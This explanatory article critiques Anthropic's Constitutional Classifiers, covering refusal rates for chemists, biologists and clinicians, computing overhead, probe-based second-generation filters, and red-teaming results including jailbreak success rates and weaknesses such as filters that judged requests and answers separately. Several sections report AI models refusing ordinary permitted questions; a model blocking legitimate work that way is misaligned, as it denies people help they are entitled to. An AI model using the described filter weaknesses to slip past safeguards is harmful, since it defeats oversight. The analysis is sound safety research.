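# Critiques of Constitutional Classifiers: refusals of harmless questions, computing cost, narrow scope and determined attackers

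## What Constitutional Classifiers are and what the 2025 paper claimed

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic places around its Claude language models to block help with weapons of mass destruction. One filter reads what the user sends, and another reads the model's answer as the model produces it. Both filters are themselves language models. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. Mrinank Sharma, Jorrit Kruthoff and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025, in a paper that reported thousands of hours of attacks by testers working for bounties. They also gave figures for the harmless questions the filters refused and the extra computing they required. Critics have often based their arguments on those figures, which describe two different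 systems.

### Why safety training left a gap

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about making chemical or biological weapons. This training teaches refusal by example, so a request worded unlike any of the examples can still get an answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the work, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had safety training but no filters. The team had discarded any prompt too garbled to draw a harmful answer even from a model without safety training, so the 86% is the success rate of a strong set of attacks and is a poor guide to how often casual attempts succeed.

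A smaller comparison in the 2025 paper supports the same conclusion. The team ran a random tenth of its human testers' prompts against several versions of the model. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained version to about 14%. Both rates are low, probably because the testers had often reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very dangerous. The rate fell to 2% with a filter on the input, and to 0.5% with filters on both input and output.

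More training of the same sort looked unpromising. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained models on successful attacks, but what the models learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Engineers can also retrain a separate filter without changing the model it protects (labelled the "guarded model" in the report's later figures). Anthropic had a pressing reason to want a better defence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, allows it to release a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a jailbreak removes those safeguards.

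### Why the target was universal jailbreaks

The authors aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, not every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher whose team found and reported attacks on the classifiers for Anthropic, contrasts this with a model that once "said something toxic". The authors had in mind a non-expert attempting a long technical process, who needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row and has no good way of telling which answers are wrong.

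Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model. Suppose that building a weapon takes a number of steps, all of which must succeed. A novice with full answers from an unprotected model succeeds at each step with probability 0.95, and a novice with half the detail succeeds with probability 0.5. The best human tester, pooling every attack that person submitted, got full detail on six of the ten test questions. The authors therefore assume that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail at 60% of the steps and half the detail at the rest:

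0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step.

Over 50 steps, the novice with the unprotected model finishes about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power of 50), while the novice facing the filters finishes about twice in a million attempts (0.77 to the power of 50). The paper's own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

That is a very large effect for a filter that lets a fair amount through, and it depends on assuming that one failed step ends the project. The paper acknowledges that real novices could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Each successful retry moves the 0.77 back towards 0.95, and small changes in that number make a huge difference over 50 steps. The paper calls the model illustrative, which seems right.

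In *Constitutional Classifiers*, posted on the day of the announcement, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the testers' goal was a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The multi-step argument is a good reply to Willison if the attacker is a novice, but a much weaker one if the attacker is a trained chemist who is stuck at one point and needs one answer. The definition of "universal" also requires a jailbreak to work on only a majority of the target questions, whereas in the bounty programme Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. This stricter standard made it more likely that nobody would find a universal jailbreak, which was the headline result.

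### From constitution to blocked answer

Work on a classifier starts with the constitution, which has one part describing harmful content and another describing harmless content. Anthropic illustrates the distinction with recipes for mustard, which are allowed, and recipes for mustard gas, which are not. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, as well as ways around export controls and supplier screening. The harmless part covers dozens of categories, including household cleaning products, school laboratory procedures, metallurgy and the chemistry of cooking.

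The authors deliberately included phishing scams, counterfeit money and ransomware in the harmless part too, because a chemical-weapons classifier should learn to recognise only chemical weapons. Other crimes are left to the guarded model's safety training. Anyone who treats the classifiers as a general safety filter will misjudge their failures and successes.

Next, the team has Claude write many requests and answers for each category. It expands this set by translating the examples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then adds a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor. Because the examples come from the written rules, the team can respond to a new threat by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without first collecting real dangerous conversations.

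The input classifier judges a conversation by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), the task on which language models do most of their learning. The team wraps the conversation in fixed instructions that end in an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The classifier's score is the probability it gives to the possible endings, and the system blocks the request if that score passes a threshold. The instructions are deliberately strict in places. For example, they count any attempt to converse in cipher as harmful, whatever the cipher conceals.

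The output classifier has to check each answer before it is complete, because Claude shows users the text as it generates it. The team therefore gave this classifier a value head, a small added layer that produces a score after every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

During training, the classifier's prediction after T tokens combines two quantities:

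p = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far).

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, which it reaches three-quarters of the way through training. At the start, the classifier learns from its current score alone, which keeps early learning stable. By the end, it learns from the highest score so far, so a high score at any point in the answer counts against the whole answer. This matches how the classifier is used, where one high score is enough to end the reply. Next-token prediction was more accurate for judging answers too, but the authors gave up some of that accuracy because the value head made it simpler to check text as it streams.

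To test whether the output classifier stops harmful answers soon enough, the authors checked about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. They cut off each answer it had flagged at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, another language model classified the shortened text as already containing harmful information. So late stopping was a minor problem on this set of attacks.

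The thresholds matter at least as much as the architecture. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions, and the team can choose any setting. A claim about the classifiers' robustness therefore means little without the refusal rate at the same setting.

### Who did the work, and who answers for it

Kruthoff is one of several first authors whom the paper credits with equal contributions. Its contribution statement lists Kruthoff among the six people who led the classifier training and among the five who led the classifier experiments and analysis. Other colleagues built the synthetic data pipelines and ran the bounty programme. Kruthoff previously worked in theoretical physics. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Jorrit Kruthoff*, a profile of a past member, lists a doctorate from Amsterdam in 2019, a postdoctoral post at Stanford and research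 on black holes and quantum gravity. Before the classifiers paper, Kruthoff (2024) studied language models in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, tracing which parts of a small network add digits and which carry the one.

Sharma and several others from the first team co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second generation of the classifiers, but Kruthoff did not. Kruthoff also does not appear to have replied to critics in public. The speakers in Anthropic's video discussion of the method were Sharma, Jerry Wei, Ethan Perez and Meg Tong, according to getAbstract's summary, *Defending Against AI Jailbreaks* (2025). Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, has since resigned, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*. The replies to the objections are therefore those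 of the team and of Anthropic, not Kruthoff's own.

### Two systems in one paper

The 2025 paper evaluates a prototype and a later, improved system. They differ in almost every respect that matters to the criticism.

| | Prototype system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model |
| Constitution | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
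| Tested by | People, for over 3,000 estimated hours | Automated attacks only |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Attack success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Extra computing | High, by Anthropic's account | 23.7% of the cost of the guarded model |

The paper's human test and its small increases in refusals and computing come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused nearly half of all requests, which made it impossible to sell. The commercially viable version had been tested only on machine-generated prompts. The abstract attributes the human result to "an early classifier-guarded LLM" and the small increases to "enhanced classifiers", but a reader could easily miss that these are different systems.

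The two results also measure different things. The 4.4% is a share of individual prompts, while the human test measured whether any single strategy worked on every question. The authors report that no single transformation in the automated set got answers to all ten questions, which makes the results somewhat easier to compare. The threshold for a harmful answer also differed. Human testers had to get at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, while an automated attack could count as successful if the answer covered a quarter of the topics.

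Summaries tend to treat the two systems as one. getAbstract, for example, describes false refusals falling from over 40% to under 0.4%, though that fall came partly from better methods and partly from the switch to a narrower constitution. The 2025 paper also gives a fairer comparison, in which the team applied the improved method to the constitution that the human testers had faced. These classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and stopped more of the testers' old prompts than the prototype had. This is the paper's best evidence that robustness and low refusals can go together. However, the test reused prompts written to beat the prototype, and the team warns that the result may not be fully representative because attackers adapt to the system they face. In a public demonstration the following month, people attacked chemical-weapons classifiers directly, and one group of participants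 found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's researchers have also changed their minds about the improved system's refusal and overhead figures. The 2025 abstract presented these figures, 0.38% and 23.7%, as evidence that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, cited the same refusal figure and a 23% overhead, and wrote that these had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They had a better system to present by then, so they could be expected to describe the old one somewhat more harshly.

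### The objections

The main criticisms are these, and the authors got to most of them first:

- The filters refuse harmless questions, which the authors admitted in their own limitations, where they called the prototype's refusal rates "impractically high".
- They make every conversation more expensive to run, a fault that Anthropic acknowledged in the prototype when it announced the work.
- They learn from synthetic examples, which may not resemble what real users and real attackers write; the authors' limitations leave this out, although their advice to other developers warns that poor examples can make a classifier worse.
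- They cover a narrow domain, and the authors conceded that they had tested them only in a chatbot with preset questions, while United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* adds that the filters judged requests and answers separately and so missed attacks visible only in the two together.
- They may not hold against determined attackers, as the authors expected when they wrote that vulnerabilities "will likely emerge with continued testing".

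## Refusals of harmless questions and the synthetic data behind them

Sharma and colleagues measured the increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals by comparing how many of 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations Claude refused with and without the improved classifiers. The difference amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant in its announcement, but that mostly reflects the size of the sample. Treated as a simple count, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The sample also came only from people on the Free and Pro plans, so it leaves out the companies and laboratories that use Claude through its API.

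A larger problem is that the figure averages over all users. Most people never ask Claude about chemistry, so a chemical-weapons filter will rarely affect them. Suppose one conversation in a hundred were about chemistry and the filter blocked a third of those. Chemists would find the product nearly useless, but the average refusal rate would rise by only a third of a percentage point.

### What happens to chemists

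The 2025 paper reports three measurements for chemistry alone, all in its appendices. In two of them, the improved classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of school and university exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which specialists wrote at graduate level.

Exam questions are a poor guide to what people type into a chatbot, so the team also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. Claude refused 3.6% of these on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The team calls the extra refusals "relatively moderate". Their rate is about nine times that for general traffic, and they roughly double the number of refusals for people asking about chemistry.

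How the team set the thresholds helps explain the gap. It looked for the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. The whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations. These limits all apply to general questions, and the procedure did not limit the error rate for chemists specifically, so a setting could meet every limit and still have a high error rate for them.

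A few refusals are deliberate. The blanket rule against ciphers also covers any attempt to teach the model a new language, so a novelist who wants help with an invented language could be refused even if the request has nothing to do with chemicals.

### How the training data produce the errors

A classifier trained on synthetic examples learns whatever boundary between harmful and harmless text those examples set. Each example is labeled according to the constitution category it was generated from, and no chemist checks the examples individually. The fixed pool of harmless text came from contractors rather than Claude's real traffic. This protects users' privacy, but it means the classifier is never trained on the odd, unfinished and highly technical things that real users write.

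The published constitution may help explain why graduate-level questions fared so much worse than exam questions. Most entries in its list of harmless chemistry are elementary, such as cosmetics, soap, adhesives and fireworks. The list includes chromatography and nanomaterials, but little else that resembles a research chemist's work. A classifier that has seen advanced synthesis mainly in harmful examples could easily learn to treat a question's difficulty as a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues instead suggest that judging complex technical content takes more understanding than the classifier has, and both explanations could be true.

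In one experiment, the team retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution, keeping only the fixed pool of harmless text. Including the missing examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because they affect where engineers can set the threshold. If poor harmless data leaves a classifier unable to tell a harmless question from a harmful one, engineers have to raise its threshold to keep refusals within the limit, and it then misses more attacks even though its refusal rate looks fine.

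The team then separately removed three parts of the harmless list: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as fraud. Performance fell each time, most clearly for the output classifier, and no single part stood out as most important. Classifiers built from a model with safety training did worse than those built from one without it, probably because the training had broadened what the model treated as harmful.

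Sharma and colleagues also ran into the labelling problem. For the prototype, they added examples from automated red teaming, in which a language model invents attacks, and these helped. They left such examples out of the improved system because, in preliminary experiments, the supposedly benign ones were so close to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier. Dropping badly labelled data is sensible, but it left the classifier with fewer harmless questions close to the boundary to learn from, and these are the ones working chemists are most likely to ask. This may have contributed to the 26%, although the experiments with the harmless list do not test it.

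### The authors' replies

The authors first reply that the errors will shrink as classifiers grow. They trained classifiers of several sizes, held robustness constant at 20%, and found that the larger ones generally blocked fewer of the harmless GPQA and MMLU questions. The trend is encouraging, but the improved system blocked about 95% of attacks, and errors on hard chemistry might not fall as quickly at so strict a setting. Larger classifiers also cost more to run, which strengthens the objection about computing cost.

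Their other reply is that the constitution can be rewritten. In preliminary experiments, the team found topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false positives. This is an advantage of the method, but it relies on somebody noticing which topics are refused too often, and real traffic is the best place to find them.

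A year later, the team moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Cunningham and colleagues listed training data "more representative of production traffic" among the changes that could improve classifiers. They also suggested synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The headline improvement in the 2026 paper is a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but more than nine-tenths of that fall came before the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation arrangement, they found that it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

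Much of the early fall in refusals probably came from a stricter target. In 2025 the team allowed its thresholds to raise refusals by up to 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, and in 2026 it set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The lower rate is still an achievement, particularly because the rebuilt system covered all CBRN weapons and the 2025 one covered only chemical weapons. The new design deserves credit mainly for keeping refusals low while using less computing power and stopping more attacks.

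The two headline figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase, so it leaves out requests that Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes requests the classifiers were right to catch, and this makes the newer figure look worse than it should. The difference in units has the opposite effect, because the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries, and a long conversation gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. The newer figure also comes from a month of traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the mix of users may have been quite different. Refusals almost certainly fell a good deal, but the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure how much.

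Like the 0.38%, the 0.05% is an average over all users, and it may hide a higher refusal rate for the same people. The final system relies partly on a probe, a small detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

### Protein designers and Claude Opus 4.7

In 2026, biologists had more reason than chemists to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein design tasks. The tasks come in sets of three, which involve the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. A model that judges risk well should help with the human protein and be increasingly cautious with the other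 two targets.

Three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) refused about a third of the tasks on human proteins, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All four refused every task in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's greater strictness made no difference there. On human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Some other companies' models were also strict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the tasks on human proteins, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of them, yet still refused 81.7% of the most dangerous group.

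Users complained in April 2026 that Opus 4.7 refused too much, and these results support that complaint for protein design. The results do not establish whether a Constitutional Classifier was responsible. Some of the evidence suggests a filter was, since 99.8% of Claude's refusals cited safety policy, as a standard block would. On a separate set of 15 plainly dangerous prompts, every Claude refusal was returned as a content-filter block. But Weidener and colleagues could not see inside Anthropic's system, and they attribute the effect to the whole service, including both the filters and the model.

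The benchmark's definition of "benign" is also debatable, because it depends only on the target. Anthropic later listed molecular design among the subjects it deliberately restricts, so it might regard some of these refusals as correct.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biology block

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, an arrangement Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said it blocked so much because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and because dangerous work can look very much like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to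 delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

At launch Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards, which also covered subjects such as cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers found much higher rates in some subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small self-published test, seconds0 put 120 MMLU questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions and all 15 on high-school biology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

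*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed account. It tested Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions, scoring every answer against a fixed key and counting refusals separately from mistakes. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six sets and none in the other two, which were about radiology images.

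| Question set | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | Specialist clinical cases | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 12.4% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions on research abstracts | 20.0% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of any text set. Fable 5 was generally the most accurate of the four on the questions it answered. On MedQA, 92.3% of its refusals were in the part of the exam that covers basic science, which supplied only 45.1% of the questions it answered. In RareBench, the most heavily refused cases were largely inherited metabolic disorders in children, described only by a list of symptoms. Answering either kind of question seems unlikely to help someone build a weapon. When the researchers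 removed the clinical framing from the RareBench prompt and retried the refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not say whether the classifier or the model was refusing. They doubted it was the classifier partly because Anthropic had said flagged queries pass to Opus 4.8, whereas all 1,945 of their refusals came back labelled as Fable 5. But the fallback may simply have been off. According to IntuitionLabs, developers who use the programming interface have to switch it on, and without it a blocked request returns a refusal. Most of the refused responses to the MedXpertQA text questions were empty, and 39 of the 305 contained clinical reasoning that the system had then blocked, as one would expect from filters on the input and the output. Together with Anthropic's admission that it had blocked almost all biology, this makes the classifier the likelier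 cause, though the study does not prove it.

### The August rewrite and verified access

Anthropic then updated the biology classifier using the method described in the 2025 paper. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Okonkwo and colleagues had seen these kinds of questions refused, so the refusal rates they reported apply only to Fable 5 before August.

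This is good evidence that rewriting the constitution works quickly. It also weakens the claim that synthetic data must produce a crude filter, since Anthropic fixed most of the problem with more synthetic data. But about one in seven of the old fallbacks remained, and some of them were intentional. Anthropic kept a safety margin in which the classifier blocks requests that are very probably harmless. It also continued to restrict virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier would not help a virologist, because the rules require it to block the virologist's work.

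Anthropic offers those users verified access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals use Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This is a reasonable way to handle questions whose danger depends on who is asking, but IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invite-only, so it doesn't help scientists without an invitation. Fable 5.1, the next version, still sent such questions to a weaker model. In a passage about cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

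### Whether strictness has to cost this much

Anthropic's defenders could argue that any filter strict enough to stop weapons research will also block some harmless biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on 52 models. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio: 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should always answer. Many of the 144 cover sensitive subjects such as virology at a harmless level, to test whether a model can distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones.

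Of the 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous prompts (96.4%) and answered the smallest share of harmless ones (76.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind on both measures. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The two Claude models' mistakes clustered in subjects near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a biology student would encounter them much less often than a biosecurity researcher. The scores count a block by a developer's filter the same as a refusal by the model, so it is unclear how much of this pattern was due to the classifiers.

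Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous prompts to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Marshall and colleagues found that its refusals had shifted almost entirely to the programming interface, which suggests that Google had added a filter outside the model, much as Anthropic does. They conclude that a model can be made safer without becoming less useful. The evidence partly supports this, but Gemini was still answering about a quarter of the dangerous prompts. No model in the study both refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts and answered more than 90% of the harmless ones.

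## What the classifiers cost to run

The classifiers add computing to every conversation, whereas over-refusal affects only people whose questions look suspicious. Sharma and colleagues reported a 23.7% overhead, and press reports disagreed about whether that was a lot. VentureBeat said the system did not need much computing, while Techzine pointed out that it would raise costs and energy use. A year later, United Nations University listed "Too Expensive" first among the old classifiers' faults.

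### Rebuilding the 23.7%

The 2025 paper explains its method in an appendix but does not show the calculation, so readers have to reconstruct it from Anthropic's prices. The team sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The inputs are probably so long because each one includes the whole conversation so far and any attached documents.

Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose input price had just fallen to $0.80 per million tokens, as announced in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). At those rates, an average exchange costs:

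| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | 5.797 cents |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | 0.911 cents |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | 1.546 cents |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | 0.049 cents |

The classifiers cost 1.595 cents and Sonnet costs 6.708 cents, an overhead of 23.8%. This is so close to Sharma and colleagues' figure of 23.7% that they very likely calculated theirs the same way. The input classifier also writes a single token, which costs almost nothing. The output classifier writes none, because its value head produces a score directly.

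The same method gives figures that the paper does not report. The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the extra cost, so the overhead depends heavily on what people use Claude for. It is about 5% ($0.80 against $15) when nearly all the tokens are output, as with a one-line request for a long story, and about 27% ($0.80 against $3) when nearly all are input, as with a request for a one-line summary of a long report.

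The prototype's classifiers were the size of Sonnet, and at Sonnet's prices the overhead is about 89%. By this estimate, the drop to 24% came entirely from switching to a cheaper model.

The paper also describes 23.7% as the lowest overhead among the filters it compared. The other filters were all copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the team had given instructions but no special training. At list prices, a basic version would add about 89% to the cost, and one that reasons in writing before it answers would add about 100%. The comparison is therefore mostly between a small model and a large one. Part of the saving does come from training, which allowed a small model to do the job well.

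### What the estimate assumes

Sharma and colleagues used prices as a stand-in for computing costs. Prices include a profit margin, which may differ between Sonnet and Haiku, so the true cost ratio could be higher or lower.

They also assumed that the system caches the classifiers' fixed instructions rather than processing them again each time. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for recently cached input. If Sonnet and the input classifier could both reuse the entire input, the overhead would fall to about 14%. In practice, caching would achieve only part of this saving, because every exchange includes new input.

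Finally, the estimate assumes, for simplicity, that the output classifier reads each finished answer once instead of scoring it as Claude writes. The 2026 paper contains some evidence that this assumption mattered.

### Reusing work the model has already done

Within months, Anthropic's researchers were looking for filters that needed less computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the guarded model and the input classifier read the same text. As the text passes through its layers, the guarded model turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. These already contain a good deal of information about the text's meaning, so a filter that starts from them can skip most of the computation.

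The team tried two ways of doing this for questions about biological weapons. One retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier. The other used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much computing as the guarded model. The best probes added almost no computing and performed about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much as the guarded model.

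A probe that averaged its score over the whole input did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. In a long text, a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. The team fixed this by using the highest value of a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

The researchers also put cheap and expensive filters together. If every input goes through a cheap first stage, and a fraction f goes on to an expensive second stage, then

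total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage.

This arrangement cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy when the first stage was a probe or a retrained layer. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic withheld the true costs for commercial reasons and published illustrative figures instead. Nobody had yet attacked these filters directly; the test used recorded attacks on a different system.

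### The second-generation design

In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues built and tested three successive designs and compared the compute each used with that of a rebuilt version of the first generation, set at 100. The last column below converts these figures into a share of the guarded model's compute, assuming the first generation added 23.7%.

| System | Relative cost | Approximate share of the guarded model's cost |
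|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The first change replaced the two separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It first judges the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless only out of context. The change raised the cost of running the system by half because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

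That increase is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate, in which reading the answers was only about 3% of the filters' cost. For the total to rise by half, reading the answers with Haiku must have cost at least half as much as reading the inputs, or roughly 16 times what the 2025 method implies. Checking answers as they stream probably explains part of the difference, and longer answers or savings from caching the inputs could also have contributed. The 23.7% figure is best treated as a rough estimate for one kind of traffic.

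The second change was the cascade. A small classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the main one, read everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic. It could be oversuspicious because a false alarm led to a second check, not a refusal. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient main classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

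The small classifier still ran on every conversation and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computing cost. The third change replaced it with a linear probe.

### How the probe works

At each token t, the probe calculates

z = w · ψ + b.

Here ψ is the list of the guarded model's activations at that token from all its layers, w is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant. A standard function then turns z into the probability that the exchange is harmful.

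A probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and, by their figures, 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads all these activations needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

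A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. During training, the team therefore averaged z over the latest 16 tokens, so that only a run of suspicious tokens counts as a warning. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In deployment, the system uses a moving average instead:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This gives a similar result, and the system has to remember only one number between tokens.

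Training was also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, since it appears once with each label. The team solved this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the smoothed score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then add little to the total error, so it can score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. This method also worked better than the one the team had used to train the first generation's output classifier, which gradually shifted to the highest score.

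When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Averaging their scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier, which did not run on the rest.

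### Is it really one per cent?

Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives an overhead of about 0.8%. Anthropic's figure is "roughly 1%" if the system runs on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as the Sonnet models, so the two estimates are not equivalent. At Opus 4's list price, the first-generation classifiers would have added about 4.8%, and the new system should add less than 0.2%.

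Another estimate starts from the escalation rate. If Haiku 4.5 reads 5.5% of exchanges, and these are of average length, it adds about 1.6% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5 or 0.3% to that of Opus 4. Estimates from list prices range from under 0.2% to 1.6%, depending on the method and the model. Anthropic's figure is probably the best available because the company knows its real computing costs, but even the highest of the other estimates is small.

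Anthropic's chief executive gave a higher number in the same month. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that classifiers were "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models, but he did not name the models or the type of classifier. The two statements may describe different systems, since Amodei's number would fit the 4.8% for first-generation classifiers on Opus 4.

### The price of the saving

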